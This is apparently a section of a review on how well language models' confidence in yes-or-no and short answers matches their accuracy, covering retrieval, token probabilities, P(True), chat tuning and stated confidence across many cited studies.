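After reading "born in 1948", a model may give the token "yes" a probability of 0.999. That may be a fair measure of how clear the sentence is, but the model can't tell from the sentence whether the record is wrong or is about someone else with the same name. Ignoring errors that cancel out, the first two steps limit the confidence to 0.97, however well the model reads.

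### What retrieved text does to confidence

The strongest argument for retrieval is that many errors come from missing information, which a search can supply. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), models had to assign scientific claims to the right confidence category. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3% when it searched the web first. The test measured how well the model judged the support for a claim, not whether its confidence in its own answers was calibrated.

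Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested that more directly in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, using short factual questions, none of them yes-or-no. They gave models of about 7 billion parameters either no passages, ten passages without the answer, or nine passages without the answer and one with it. The unhelpful passages were hard to dismiss because they resembled the question in wording and meaning. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better, for agreement among 16 sampled answers and for one version of stated confidence.

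| Questions and measure | No passages | Ten unhelpful | One helpful, nine unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, agreement | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 |
| English, stated | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Chinese, agreement | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.078 |
| Chinese, stated | 0.477 | 0.441 | 0.119 |

One helpful passage improved every score, partly because the models got more answers right. Ten unhelpful passages made agreement a worse guide to correctness, but the scores for stated confidence improved. This improvement is hard to interpret because the scores leave out questions the model refused to answer, and refusals became much more common. Qwen2.5-7B refused 3% of questions without passages and 36% with ten unhelpful ones. It also refused 36% of the questions it could normally answer from memory.

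*NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included yes-or-no questions from a test called StrategyQA. Four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters read three Wikipedia passages and then stated their confidence. The ECE was between 0.17 and 0.27 on StrategyQA, compared with 0.35 to 0.76 on three sets of short-answer questions. The ECE can be lower on yes-or-no questions even if the models are no better at judging their answers, because guessing gets about half of them right and a confidence that is always high is therefore less far off. The AUROC on StrategyQA was only 0.49 to 0.62, so the stated confidence was close to useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

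Liu and colleagues then varied the passages, using two of the models and only short-answer questions. They started with one passage that supported the right answer and added two written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Passages supporting a wrong answer damaged calibration the most, but the models' average confidence stayed about the same. Irrelevant passages raised average confidence. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) cites a similar 2023 finding by Slobodkin and colleagues that models expressed more confidence when given passages insufficient to answer the question.

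If one document gives 1948 as the year of birth and another gives 1952, confidence in "yes" should fall toward 0.5 unless one source is clearly more reliable or the model has other evidence. Liu and colleagues trained models to judge each passage before answering and to fall back on memory when passages conflict. With about 2,000 training examples, the average ECE on StrategyQA fell from 0.40 to 0.31, which is still poor.

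Searching can also make a model more confident in the answers it still gets wrong. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked at short factual questions that a small Qwen2.5 model got wrong with and without search. Its average stated confidence on these was 0.88 from memory, 0.90 with a search tool, and 0.95 after training to use the tool. On maths problems, a tool that runs code instead lowered confidence in wrong answers from 0.97 to 0.91, and to 0.89 after training. Xuan and colleagues suggest that exact feedback from running code limits overconfidence, and they expect the same of SQL queries, which they did not test.

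The measure covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't show that search made calibration worse overall. Accuracy on the factual questions rose from 16% to 43% with search and training, and the gap between confidence and accuracy may well have narrowed. But when an answer is wrong, the user has even less warning than before.

### Deciding when to look something up

Lookups cost time and money, and unhelpful passages can do harm, so a model that could answer from memory may be better off without them. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, turn this into a rule. A right answer from memory earns 1 point, a right answer after a lookup earns a smaller amount g, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The model should look something up when

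g × P(right after lookup) ≥ P(right from memory).

The test of the rule used Qwen3-8B and 1,000 questions from PopQA, a set of short-answer questions about obscure facts, with g drawn at random between 0.1 and 0.65. The model answered 23% of the questions correctly from memory and 58% when it always looked things up. The left side of the rule was therefore never much above 0.65 × 0.58, or 0.38.

The rule fails if the model is badly overconfident. The ECE of its stated confidence was 0.618. If nearly all of that was overconfidence, its stated confidence averaged about 84%, and it would almost never look anything up. Ding and colleagues therefore corrected the stated confidence with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve to questions with known answers. This cut the ECE to 0.029. They put the corrected number in the prompt and let the model decide whether to look up the answer.

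| Method | Questions looked up | Right answers | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never look up | 0% | 23% | 0.226 |
| Always look up | 100% | 58% | 0.213 |
| Model decides without the number | 61% | 50% | 0.283 |
| Model decides with the number | 65% | 51% | 0.293 |

The corrected number added only 0.010 points, about the size of the sampling error in either average. Most of the gain came from letting the model reason about each question before deciding. The low ECE is not strong evidence either, because a constant confidence of 0.23 would be almost perfectly calibrated on these questions. With that constant, the rule would depend only on the cost of a lookup and would score about 0.26 points.

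The same rule applies to yes-or-no questions, but g has to be higher for a lookup to be worthwhile, because a calibrated model has a confidence of at least 0.5 in the likelier answer. If the model is 80% sure from memory that someone was born before 1950, and a lookup would make the answer right 94% of the time, the lookup is worthwhile only if g is at least 0.85. If the model is 60% sure, g has to be at least 0.64.

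## Reading confidence from the probability of the word "yes"

The lookup rule needs a number for how sure the model is. The token probability takes the least extra computation to get, because the program already uses it to choose the word.

Reading the probability of "yes" requires no second question or repeated answers. This probability can also take values as close as 0.731 and 0.738, while agreement among ten sampled answers moves in steps of 0.1. Stated confidence is coarse too. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found that models mostly write one of a few high values.

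There is reason to expect the probability of "yes" to be calibrated, because pretraining uses the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that a well-trained base model should have few easy ways left to improve its score, because pretraining searches for them. For example, suppose a model gives its answers to two-option questions a probability of 0.7, but only 60% of them are right. Its expected logarithmic score is 0.696, and lowering every such 0.7 to 0.6 would improve it to 0.673. This adjustment is easy only if the model can work out its confidence before it starts writing. It always can with a one-word answer, because the confidence is the probability of the first token.

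Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind would improve its score. Their assumption that pretraining finds all the easy adjustments is plausible but unproven. They have to make it separately for each kind of question, because a model could be calibrated over its whole training text and still be overconfident about drug interactions if it were underconfident about something else.

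### From token probabilities to one number

To get the probability of "yes", a program asks for a one-word answer and takes the model's probabilities for the next token. It adds up those of every spelling of "yes", including "Yes", "YES" and versions with a space in front, and does the same for "no". It then divides the total for "yes" by the sum of the two totals. If "yes" has 0.70, "no" has 0.25 and all other tokens together have 0.05, the result is

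0.70 / (0.70 + 0.25) = 0.74.

Adding the probabilities of the different spellings matters because a model can split its probability between different ways of giving the same answer. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked the model T5 to describe someone who had practised for months for a driving test. T5 assigned the right answer a probability of 0.04 when it was worded as "devoted" and 0.94 when it was worded as "dedicated".

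Some of the leftover 0.05 of probability may belong to words that open a longer reply, such as "It", or "Sure" and "Certainly", which chat models often use. That reply may still say yes or no. "Probably" or "Neither" may mean that the question has no plain answer, "I" may begin a refusal, and a stray symbol may mean that the model has not followed the format.

When only 0.05 of the probability is left over, it hardly matters which answer it belongs to. If all of it would have turned into "yes", the probability of "yes" would be 0.75, and if all of it would have turned into "no", it would be 0.70. But if "yes" has 0.30 and "no" has 0.10, the formula gives 0.75 while the true probability could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.90. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, therefore recommends reporting the leftover separately, and proves that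 if the totals for "yes" and "no" have a combined error of e, the normalised probability is wrong by at most e divided by the share that the two words cover. An error of 0.03 can shift the result by up to about 0.04 if they cover 0.80, and by up to 0.15 if they cover only 0.20.

A program can also force the model to choose between the permitted words. This gives the same normalised number but hides how much probability the model gave to other words. Müller and colleagues forced the choice in their tests, but first picked the prompt that led each model to put the most probability on the permitted answers. Some researchers use the letters A and B instead of words. Models can prefer one letter whatever it stands for, so *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) assigns the letters at random.

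Reading confidence this way requires access to the token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has them, but many commercial services return only text. When Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) tested models from OpenAI and DeepSeek in *Certain but not Probable?*, both companies returned probabilities, but only for the 20 most likely tokens. If no spelling of "no" is on the list, each spelling is at most as likely as the twentieth token, and that limit is often low enough to be useful. Where a service returns no probabilities, users can only estimate them by asking the same question many times.

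### The 52-billion-parameter model

In an early study, Jiang and colleagues tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on multiple-choice questions and on questions about a passage, and found all three badly calibrated. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, T5 gave respiration a probability of 1.00 and photosynthesis 0.00.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic got much better results with larger models. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Nearly all their tests used base models.

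The true-or-false questions came from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from many researchers. Each multiple-choice question appeared twice, once with the right answer and once with a random wrong answer. The model was given the question and the proposed answer, and had to choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False". The largest model's calibration curve was close to the diagonal except near the ends, where the model was overconfident. Smaller models were less well calibrated.

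This is the best direct evidence that token probabilities can work for yes-or-no answers, since "Is this answer true?" is a yes-or-no question. But exactly half of the proposed answers were true, which isn't guaranteed with real questions, and a wrong answer picked at random may be easy to reject. The overconfidence near 0 and 1 is also serious, because users are most likely to act on those answers without checking.

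Calibration depended heavily on the format of the prompt. On multiple-choice questions, it was better when the prompt listed lettered options and the model replied with a letter than when the model had to write out the answer. Few-shot prompting, which puts some solved examples in the prompt, also improved calibration. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse, because the model tended not to choose it.

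### P(True) and the prediction of "I know"

Kadavath and colleagues then used the same format to have the model judge its own answers. The model first answered a question, for example about trivia, arithmetic or programming. A second prompt showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true. P(True) is the probability the model gave to "True" in response to this second prompt.

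Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general. The examples improved calibration more than discrimination. On short answers, it also helped to show the model five of its own answers to the question before asking about one of them.

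The model had more difficulty judging its own answers than judging the options in a multiple-choice test. That makes sense, because a model's mistakes are answers to which it gave a fairly high probability.

P(True) adds less when the answer can only be "yes" or "no". Asking whether "yes" is the right answer to a question amounts to asking the question again, so a consistent model would give the same probability both times, and any difference comes from the wording.

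In the third experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained the model to predict, before answering, whether it would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an extra output on the model to predict the share that were right. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". None of the questions were yes-or-no. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a question the model usually gets right has a higher P(IK) than one it usually gets wrong.

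| Test questions | Trained on trivia: AUROC | Brier | Trained on four tasks: AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The predictor trained on trivia was well calibrated on new trivia questions, but not on other tasks. On story completion, it gave low values to everything, and its Brier score was far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 0.5. Training on the first four tasks fixed this and also helped on the maths problems, which were in neither training set.

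P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, rose when the prompt included a relevant source. For the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised it to 78%, although the model had learned to make this estimate only from questions without sources.

A predictor like this might only learn which questions are hard for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of equal size on different text and looked at the trivia questions that only one got right. Each model's average P(IK) was about six percentage points higher on the questions it alone could answer. So the prediction contains some information about the particular model, but not much.

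### What chat tuning does to the probabilities

Most people use models that were trained further after pretraining. Instruction tuning trains a model on examples of good replies, and reinforcement learning then rewards the replies that people or a scoring program prefer. Each reply is rewarded separately, so the average reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the best reply, even if that reply is only somewhat more likely to be right. In practice, developers limit how far this training can move the model from its earlier probabilities.

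Kadavath and colleagues saw this effect when they quickly tested one such model, which looked badly miscalibrated. Dividing its scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the miscalibration on three tests. For a two-option question, this lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.86 and one of 0.90 to 0.71. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

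Newer models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after tuning. It used MMLU, a test with four-option questions from 57 subjects, and measured the ECE over all four options, both for the probability of the answer letter and for P(True).

| Model | Letter, base | Letter, chat | P(True), base | P(True), chat |
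|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

Tuning made the models slightly more accurate but much worse calibrated. It raised the ECE for the answer letters by 0.13 on average. Wrapping the question in a chat template (the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's) added another 0.03.

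The P(True) columns are closer to a yes-or-no test, because the model judged each option separately as true or false. Only a quarter of the options were right. If nearly all of the small Gemma model's ECE of 0.65 came from overconfidence, the model gave "True" an average probability of about 0.9, which would be an extreme yes-bias.

P(True) also depended on who appeared to have given the answer. It averaged 16 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's own turn than when the same answer was in the user's turn. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking about it. This lowered the ECE of P(True) by an average of 0.10 across the six open-weight models.

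Tuning can also improve calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of models on sorting users' requests by purpose. The tuned model was worse calibrated in five pairs and better in three. Tuning lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, from 0.17 to 0.07.

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested models on questions with two possible answers that even a perfect model could not be sure of. The models were given ten facts, such as age, about each of 160,000 people in US census data and had to say whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Base models gave probabilities clustered around 0.5, while tuned models often gave probabilities near 0 or 1. Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 0.07 before tuning and overconfident by 0.22 afterwards.

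This result is also evidence against relying on pretraining alone. The base models had not been through the tuning that can distort probabilities, but their ECE on the income question was still between 0.14 and 0.25. A logistic regression fitted to data on 1.5 million other people had an ECE of 0.03.

The models did better at ranking people. The chance that a high earner got a higher probability than a low earner was 0.86 for Llama 3 70B both before and after tuning, compared with 0.79 for logistic regression. Tuning pushed the probabilities toward the extremes but left their order about as informative as before.

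Müller and colleagues are more pessimistic. In tests of up to 20 models on multiple-choice questions, they found that many tuned models put nearly all their probability on one option for almost every question, though Mistral's models were an exception. They argue that this is worse than overconfidence, because no formula can restore the lost information. But they base this mainly on calibration plots, which group answers with similar confidence and so can't show whether an answer at 0.9999 is more likely to be right than one at 0.999. These are well apart on the log-odds scale, at 9.2 and 6.9, and a correction could use the difference if it helps predict which answers are right.

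### After written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose the reasoning ends with "so the two drugs do interact, and the answer is". The next word will almost certainly be "yes", whether or not the reasoning was sound, so its probability measures only how well the word fits the text before it.

The model's uncertainty has moved to the choice of reasoning. If 70% of the reasoning texts that the model might write lead to "yes" and 30% lead to "no", and each ends with the matching word at a probability of 0.999, then every single run shows a confidence of 0.999. The probability that a run ends in "yes" is still only

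0.70 × 0.999 + 0.30 × 0.001 = 0.70,

and no single run contains that figure. A program can avoid the problem by asking for the answer first, but the number then applies to an answer given without reasoning, which may be a worse answer.

The severity of this problem varies by model. Müller and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and their probabilities collapsed onto it. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept weighing several options. Their probabilities stayed spread out, and they were at least about as well calibrated as base models. The questions had four options, not two. The developers have not published enough about how they trained these models to show what caused the difference.

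When the models judged their own long answers, many gave nearly all of them a P(True) close to 1. Müller and colleagues found no meaningful connection between P(True) and whether the answers were right.

### The probability of saying something and the probability that it is true

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, object to any use of token probabilities as a measure of confidence. A token probability is the chance that the model outputs an answer, and they argue that there is no general reason for this to equal the chance that the answer is true.

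The main example is a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that continues ordinary text will say "heads" about as often as people write it in that context, which depends on writing habits as well as on coins. A model that has to predict the next toss should say "heads" every time, because it will then be right 60% of the time, whereas saying "heads" on 60% of tosses would make it right only 52% of the time. So the ideal predictor gives the word "heads" a probability of 1. Neither model's probability for the word is 0.6, and the dependable way to get 0.6 is to ask the model to state the probability of heads.

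Writing habits can badly distort the first kind of number. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

Wagner and Abend argue that the overconfidence of tuned models is not a fault, because developers train them to give the best answer, and a model that does so should put nearly all its probability on its best guess. They call it a "category error" to read that probability as the chance of being right. They accept that the probabilities models write in their answers are often poorly calibrated too, but they think better training can fix that without changing the model's purpose.

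Toney-Wails and Wails gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten prompts about chance. When told to flip a coin, both models output "heads" every time, with a probability of about 1.0. Asking for a fair coin lowered the probability only to 0.999 for GPT-4.1 and 0.998 for DeepSeek. When told to roll a die, GPT-4.1 gave "4" a probability of 0.96, or 0.92 when the prompt specified a fair die. In conversation, both models could explain the correct odds.

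A model can have the right probability available and still not use it when choosing a word. But heads and tails are both correct replies to "flip a coin", and Toney-Wails and Wails counted every reply as valid. Their test therefore can't show whether a "yes" with probability 0.9 is right more often than a "yes" with probability 0.6 on questions of fact.

### Treating the probability as a measurement

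Dixon argues that a language model's word probabilities are measurements, which a formula fitted to cases with known answers can turn into probabilities about the world. Defenders of token probabilities can therefore accept that the probability of a model saying "yes" differs from the probability that "yes" is true. The height of the mercury in a thermometer similarly becomes a good guide to temperature once someone has marked the scale. In Dixon's illustration, a model puts 0.60 of its probability on phrases that mean a patient is urgent, and the fitted formula turns this into a 0.51 chance that the patient is urgent.

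Dixon tried the method on two OpenAI models, with three possible answers per case. On reports about financial markets, word probabilities agreed with the reference answers better than the probabilities stated in the same models' answers. On new simulated cases with known probabilities, the corrected numbers came close to the true values. Rewording the prompt made little difference, but the order of the evidence mattered.

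The prompt can also bring the probability a model assigns to "True" closer to the probability that the answer is true, before any correction. If a prompt contains 20 questions with correct answers, the most likely continuation is another correct answer, so for a base model the two probabilities should be close. That may be why solved examples improved calibration so much in the experiments by Kadavath and colleagues.

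The reply fails if the probability of "yes" stops varying with how likely the answer is to be correct. A model that followed Wagner and Abend's ideal perfectly would give every best guess a probability of 1, so no formula could separate the safe answers from the doubtful ones. The tuned models in the income test were far from this ideal. Anyone with access to the token probabilities can check how close another model is by measuring its AUROC on a few hundred questions with known answers, using the log-odds so that rounding doesn't create ties.

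## Asking the model to state its confidence

The simplest way to find out how sure a model is of a "yes" is to ask it. The model replies with a number or a phrase, its stated confidence. This works with any service that returns text, whereas token probabilities are becoming harder to get. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, notes that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned token probabilities and that Google's Gemini models stopped with version 3.1 Pro.

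Stated confidence also avoids Wagner and Abend's objection to token probabilities, because "I am 70% sure that these drugs interact" is a claim about the drugs, not about the next word. Models can get one right and the other wrong. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that models can report a biased coin's odds correctly while their token probabilities for "heads" and "tails" don't match those odds.

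Asking can also work after the model has written out its reasoning, when the probability of "yes" mostly reflects how well the word fits the preceding text. A model asked for its confidence at that point can use the whole argument, including any step that was a guess, and answer 60%. But it may not do so, because the number is also generated text, and only a test can show whether it matches how often the model is right.

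### A typical prompt

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, used a fairly standard prompt for true-or-false questions. It tells the model to reason through the question, give its best answer and add a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that this answer is right. It also asks for an honest figure and a fixed output format. For the statement that the Sahara is the largest desert in the world, the sample output has three fields:

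- Reasoning: The Sahara is ...
- Answer: False
- Confidence: 0.85

The 0.85 is the confidence in "False" (Antarctica is a larger desert), not the probability that the statement is true.

A second prompt supplies a passage, a question and an answer, and asks only for the probability that the answer is correct. In the sample, the passage gives the length of the Great Wall of China as about 13,170 miles, the supplied answer is 5,500, and the output is 0.15, which is the probability of "yes, that is correct".

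### The first studies

The idea goes back to *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), which trained GPT-3 to write a confidence after its answers to arithmetic questions. In one version, the model used words instead of percentages. Five arbitrary names ("john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom") worked very slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest". The model apparently learned what each label stood for from the training examples, without help from the label's ordinary meaning.

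Chat models can state a confidence without any such training. In 2023 Tian and colleagues found that these stated confidences were better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, though later studies dispute this. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the stated confidences were still too high when the prompt was simple. Xiong and colleagues reported in 2024 that most stated confidences fell between 80% and 100% and that most were multiples of 5. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), which summarises that work, adds that asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, reduced the calibration error.

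### Eleven models on yes-or-no questions

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, committing to an analysis before running it. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, two of which are directly relevant to yes-or-no answers. For BoolQ, the models answered general-knowledge questions "True" or "False" without any source to read. For HaluEval, they judged supplied answers, about half of which were deliberately false.

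The analysis left out replies that a program could not read and 54 replies such as "maybe", and kept only questions that every model had answered. That left 2,503 of 3,270 BoolQ questions and 1,790 of 2,000 HaluEval items, 52% of which had a right answer. In the table, "stated" is the average stated confidence, and the first five models are those their makers market as reasoning models.

| Model | BoolQ: right | BoolQ: stated | BoolQ: ECE | HaluEval: stated | HaluEval: ECE |
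|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | 86% | 83% | 0.04 | 54% | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 92% | 0.08 | 96% | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 96% | 0.12 | 60% | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 96% | 0.11 | 61% | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 99% | 0.15 | 60% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 93% | 0.08 | 76% | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 93% | 0.10 | 67% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 99% | 0.15 | 60% | 0.11 |
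| Claude Haiku 3 | 78% | 90% | 0.12 | 89% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79% | 91% | 0.12 | 64% | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 86% | 0.17 | 71% | 0.20 |

On BoolQ, the eleven models averaged 82% accuracy and 92% stated confidence. Ten of them were overconfident. The results combine "True" and "False" answers, so they don't show whether overconfidence differed between the two.

The HaluEval results do show a yes-bias, because the models stated the probability that the supplied answer was right. That probability averaged 69%, when only 52% of the answers were right. Claude Sonnet 4 was the worst, averaging 96%. Even if it gave every right answer 100%, it must have given the false ones at least 91% on average. GPT-o3's ECE of 0.02 is excellent, but stating 52% every time would give an even lower ECE.

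### Hard questions and easy questions

Michael and colleagues report an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79% over all six sets. (Weighting their results for the separate sets by the number of questions gives 81% and 72%, the same nine-point gap.) The results differ widely between sets. The table shows the four sets in which the models chose their own answer from a list.

| Questions | Options | Right | Stated |
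|---|---|---|---|
| Science (SciQ) | 4 | 96% | 91% |
| Reading (SAT) | 4 | 94% | 82% |
| General knowledge (BoolQ) | 2 | 82% | 92% |
| Logic (LSAT) | 5 | 59% | 84% |

Accuracy ranges from 59% to 96%, but stated confidence ranges only from 82% to 92%. The models were overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect in people. The logic questions are the most extreme case, although only 86 of them remained in the analysis. Four models solved nearly all of them, while the other seven got between 29% and 45% right but stated confidence between 64% and 90%.

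A fifth set, LifeEval, varied the difficulty while keeping the question the same. The model guessed the age at which an American of a given sex and minimum age would die, and stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probability comes from official life tables. For the one-year range, the average stated confidence was 34% and the true probability was 10%. For the 20-year range, the figures were 81% and 92%.

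The likely cause is that stated confidence is a noisy signal, which changes less than accuracy does when questions get harder or easier. A model that always stated 85% confidence would be overconfident by 25 points on a set where it got 60% right and underconfident by 10 points on a set where it got 95% right. Subtracting ten points from every stated confidence would therefore improve calibration on questions like those in BoolQ but worsen it on easier yes-or-no questions.

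### Round numbers and "100%"

Models also round their confidences, much as people do. On LifeEval, 91% of the confidences from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for reasoning models. On BoolQ, the share ranged from 46% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to almost 100% for Claude Haiku 3. Rounding does little harm to calibration, but it creates ties. If a model writes 95% for half of its answers, a user who has time to check only some of that half can't use the confidences to decide which ones to check.

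A stated confidence of 100% deserves particular suspicion. Michael and colleagues grouped answers with a confidence of exactly 1.0 separately, but report that group's accuracy only as a point on a graph. The averages for the two Gemini models give some idea of it. Their stated confidence on BoolQ averaged 99.3%, so at least 86% of their answers must have had a confidence above 95%, yet about 15% of all their answers were wrong.

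*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reports results for Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, running without written reasoning. The model stated a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of a set of ten-option science and maths questions, but got fewer than half of those questions right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites tests in which chat-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters also stated nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

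### What reasoning adds

Reasoning models did much better than chat models on LifeEval. Their average ECE was 0.04, compared with 0.15 for chat models, and the correlation between their stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48.

Memorization may explain part of this, because the life tables are public. Michael and colleagues used another model to check whether the answers drew on specific figures from the tables. They found strong signs of this in about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 50% of those from GPT-o3. They found almost none in answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, but both still had a lower ECE (0.04 and 0.06) than any chat model.

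Reasoning models had a much smaller advantage over chat models on yes-or-no questions. On BoolQ, the average ECE was 0.10 for reasoning models and 0.12 for chat models. On HaluEval, the best and worst models were both reasoning models. However, the HaluEval prompt required only a number, with no reasoning before it, so it was a poor test of whether reasoning helps.

### Newer models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 200 unpublished questions with four options. Some needed calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something the model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% will get a Brier score of 0.1875.

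Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, a difference too small to matter on 200 questions. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst by far, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent but small model. More reasoning helped up to a point, with GPT-5 scoring 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort.

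The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, so some of the improvement comes from more accurate answers. Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident in all four categories.

Tests of models from the summer of 2026 are small, and their results differ a lot. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on 102 questions about charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were both right 97% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 98% and 89%, respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose preview version had tied for first place on ConfidenceBench, was right 84% of the time, with a stated confidence of 98%.

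*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had models match anonymous writing samples with their authors' ages. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 25% of the time with an average confidence of 86%. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63% of the time with a confidence of 64%, and sometimes declined to answer because the samples did not give enough evidence. But DeepSeek V4, another recent model, had the lowest accuracy and some of the highest confidence, and it never declined.

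Even GPT-5.6 Sol can be very overconfident on harder material. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) let its Ultra version pick open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its predictions averaged 62% for the 87 that were valid and still open, but it settled only nine (10%). The predictions were somewhat useful for ranking the problems (AUROC 0.71), though nine successes are few to judge by. If its estimates contain errors, choosing only problems with high estimates favours those it has overestimated, which makes the model look more overconfident. A forecast made before an attempt also differs from confidence in a finished answer.

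Hsiao's test is closer to yes-or-no use. Models judged whether the evidence supported each of 2,700 texts, answering true or false, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. Hsiao then added a warning to the prompt that the model had "been consistently overconfident", and an instruction to argue for "True" and then for "False" before deciding. With both additions, the calibration error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.089 to 0.038. Newer models, up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept their accuracy under this prompt, while older ones such as GPT-4o lost some. The warning might well backfire on easy questions, where models already tend to be underconfident.

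### Confidence or commitment

These tests compare the stated number with the truth, but they don't show how the model produces that number. The number is not simply the token probability put into words. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak correlation (0.13 to 0.38) between the two in older models answering short factual questions.

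Kumaran proposes that a model's stated confidence mainly reflects whether it is ready to stand by its answer. In his experiment, a model first answered a question and stated its confidence. In a second prompt, the model was shown its answer and could either send it to a user or reply "I don't know". The first prompt did not mention this choice.

Kumaran found that a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would later send or withhold an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Across 46 comparisons with eight models, the AUROC for separating sent answers from withheld ones was on average 0.16 higher than the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. For token probabilities, the two AUROCs were about equal.

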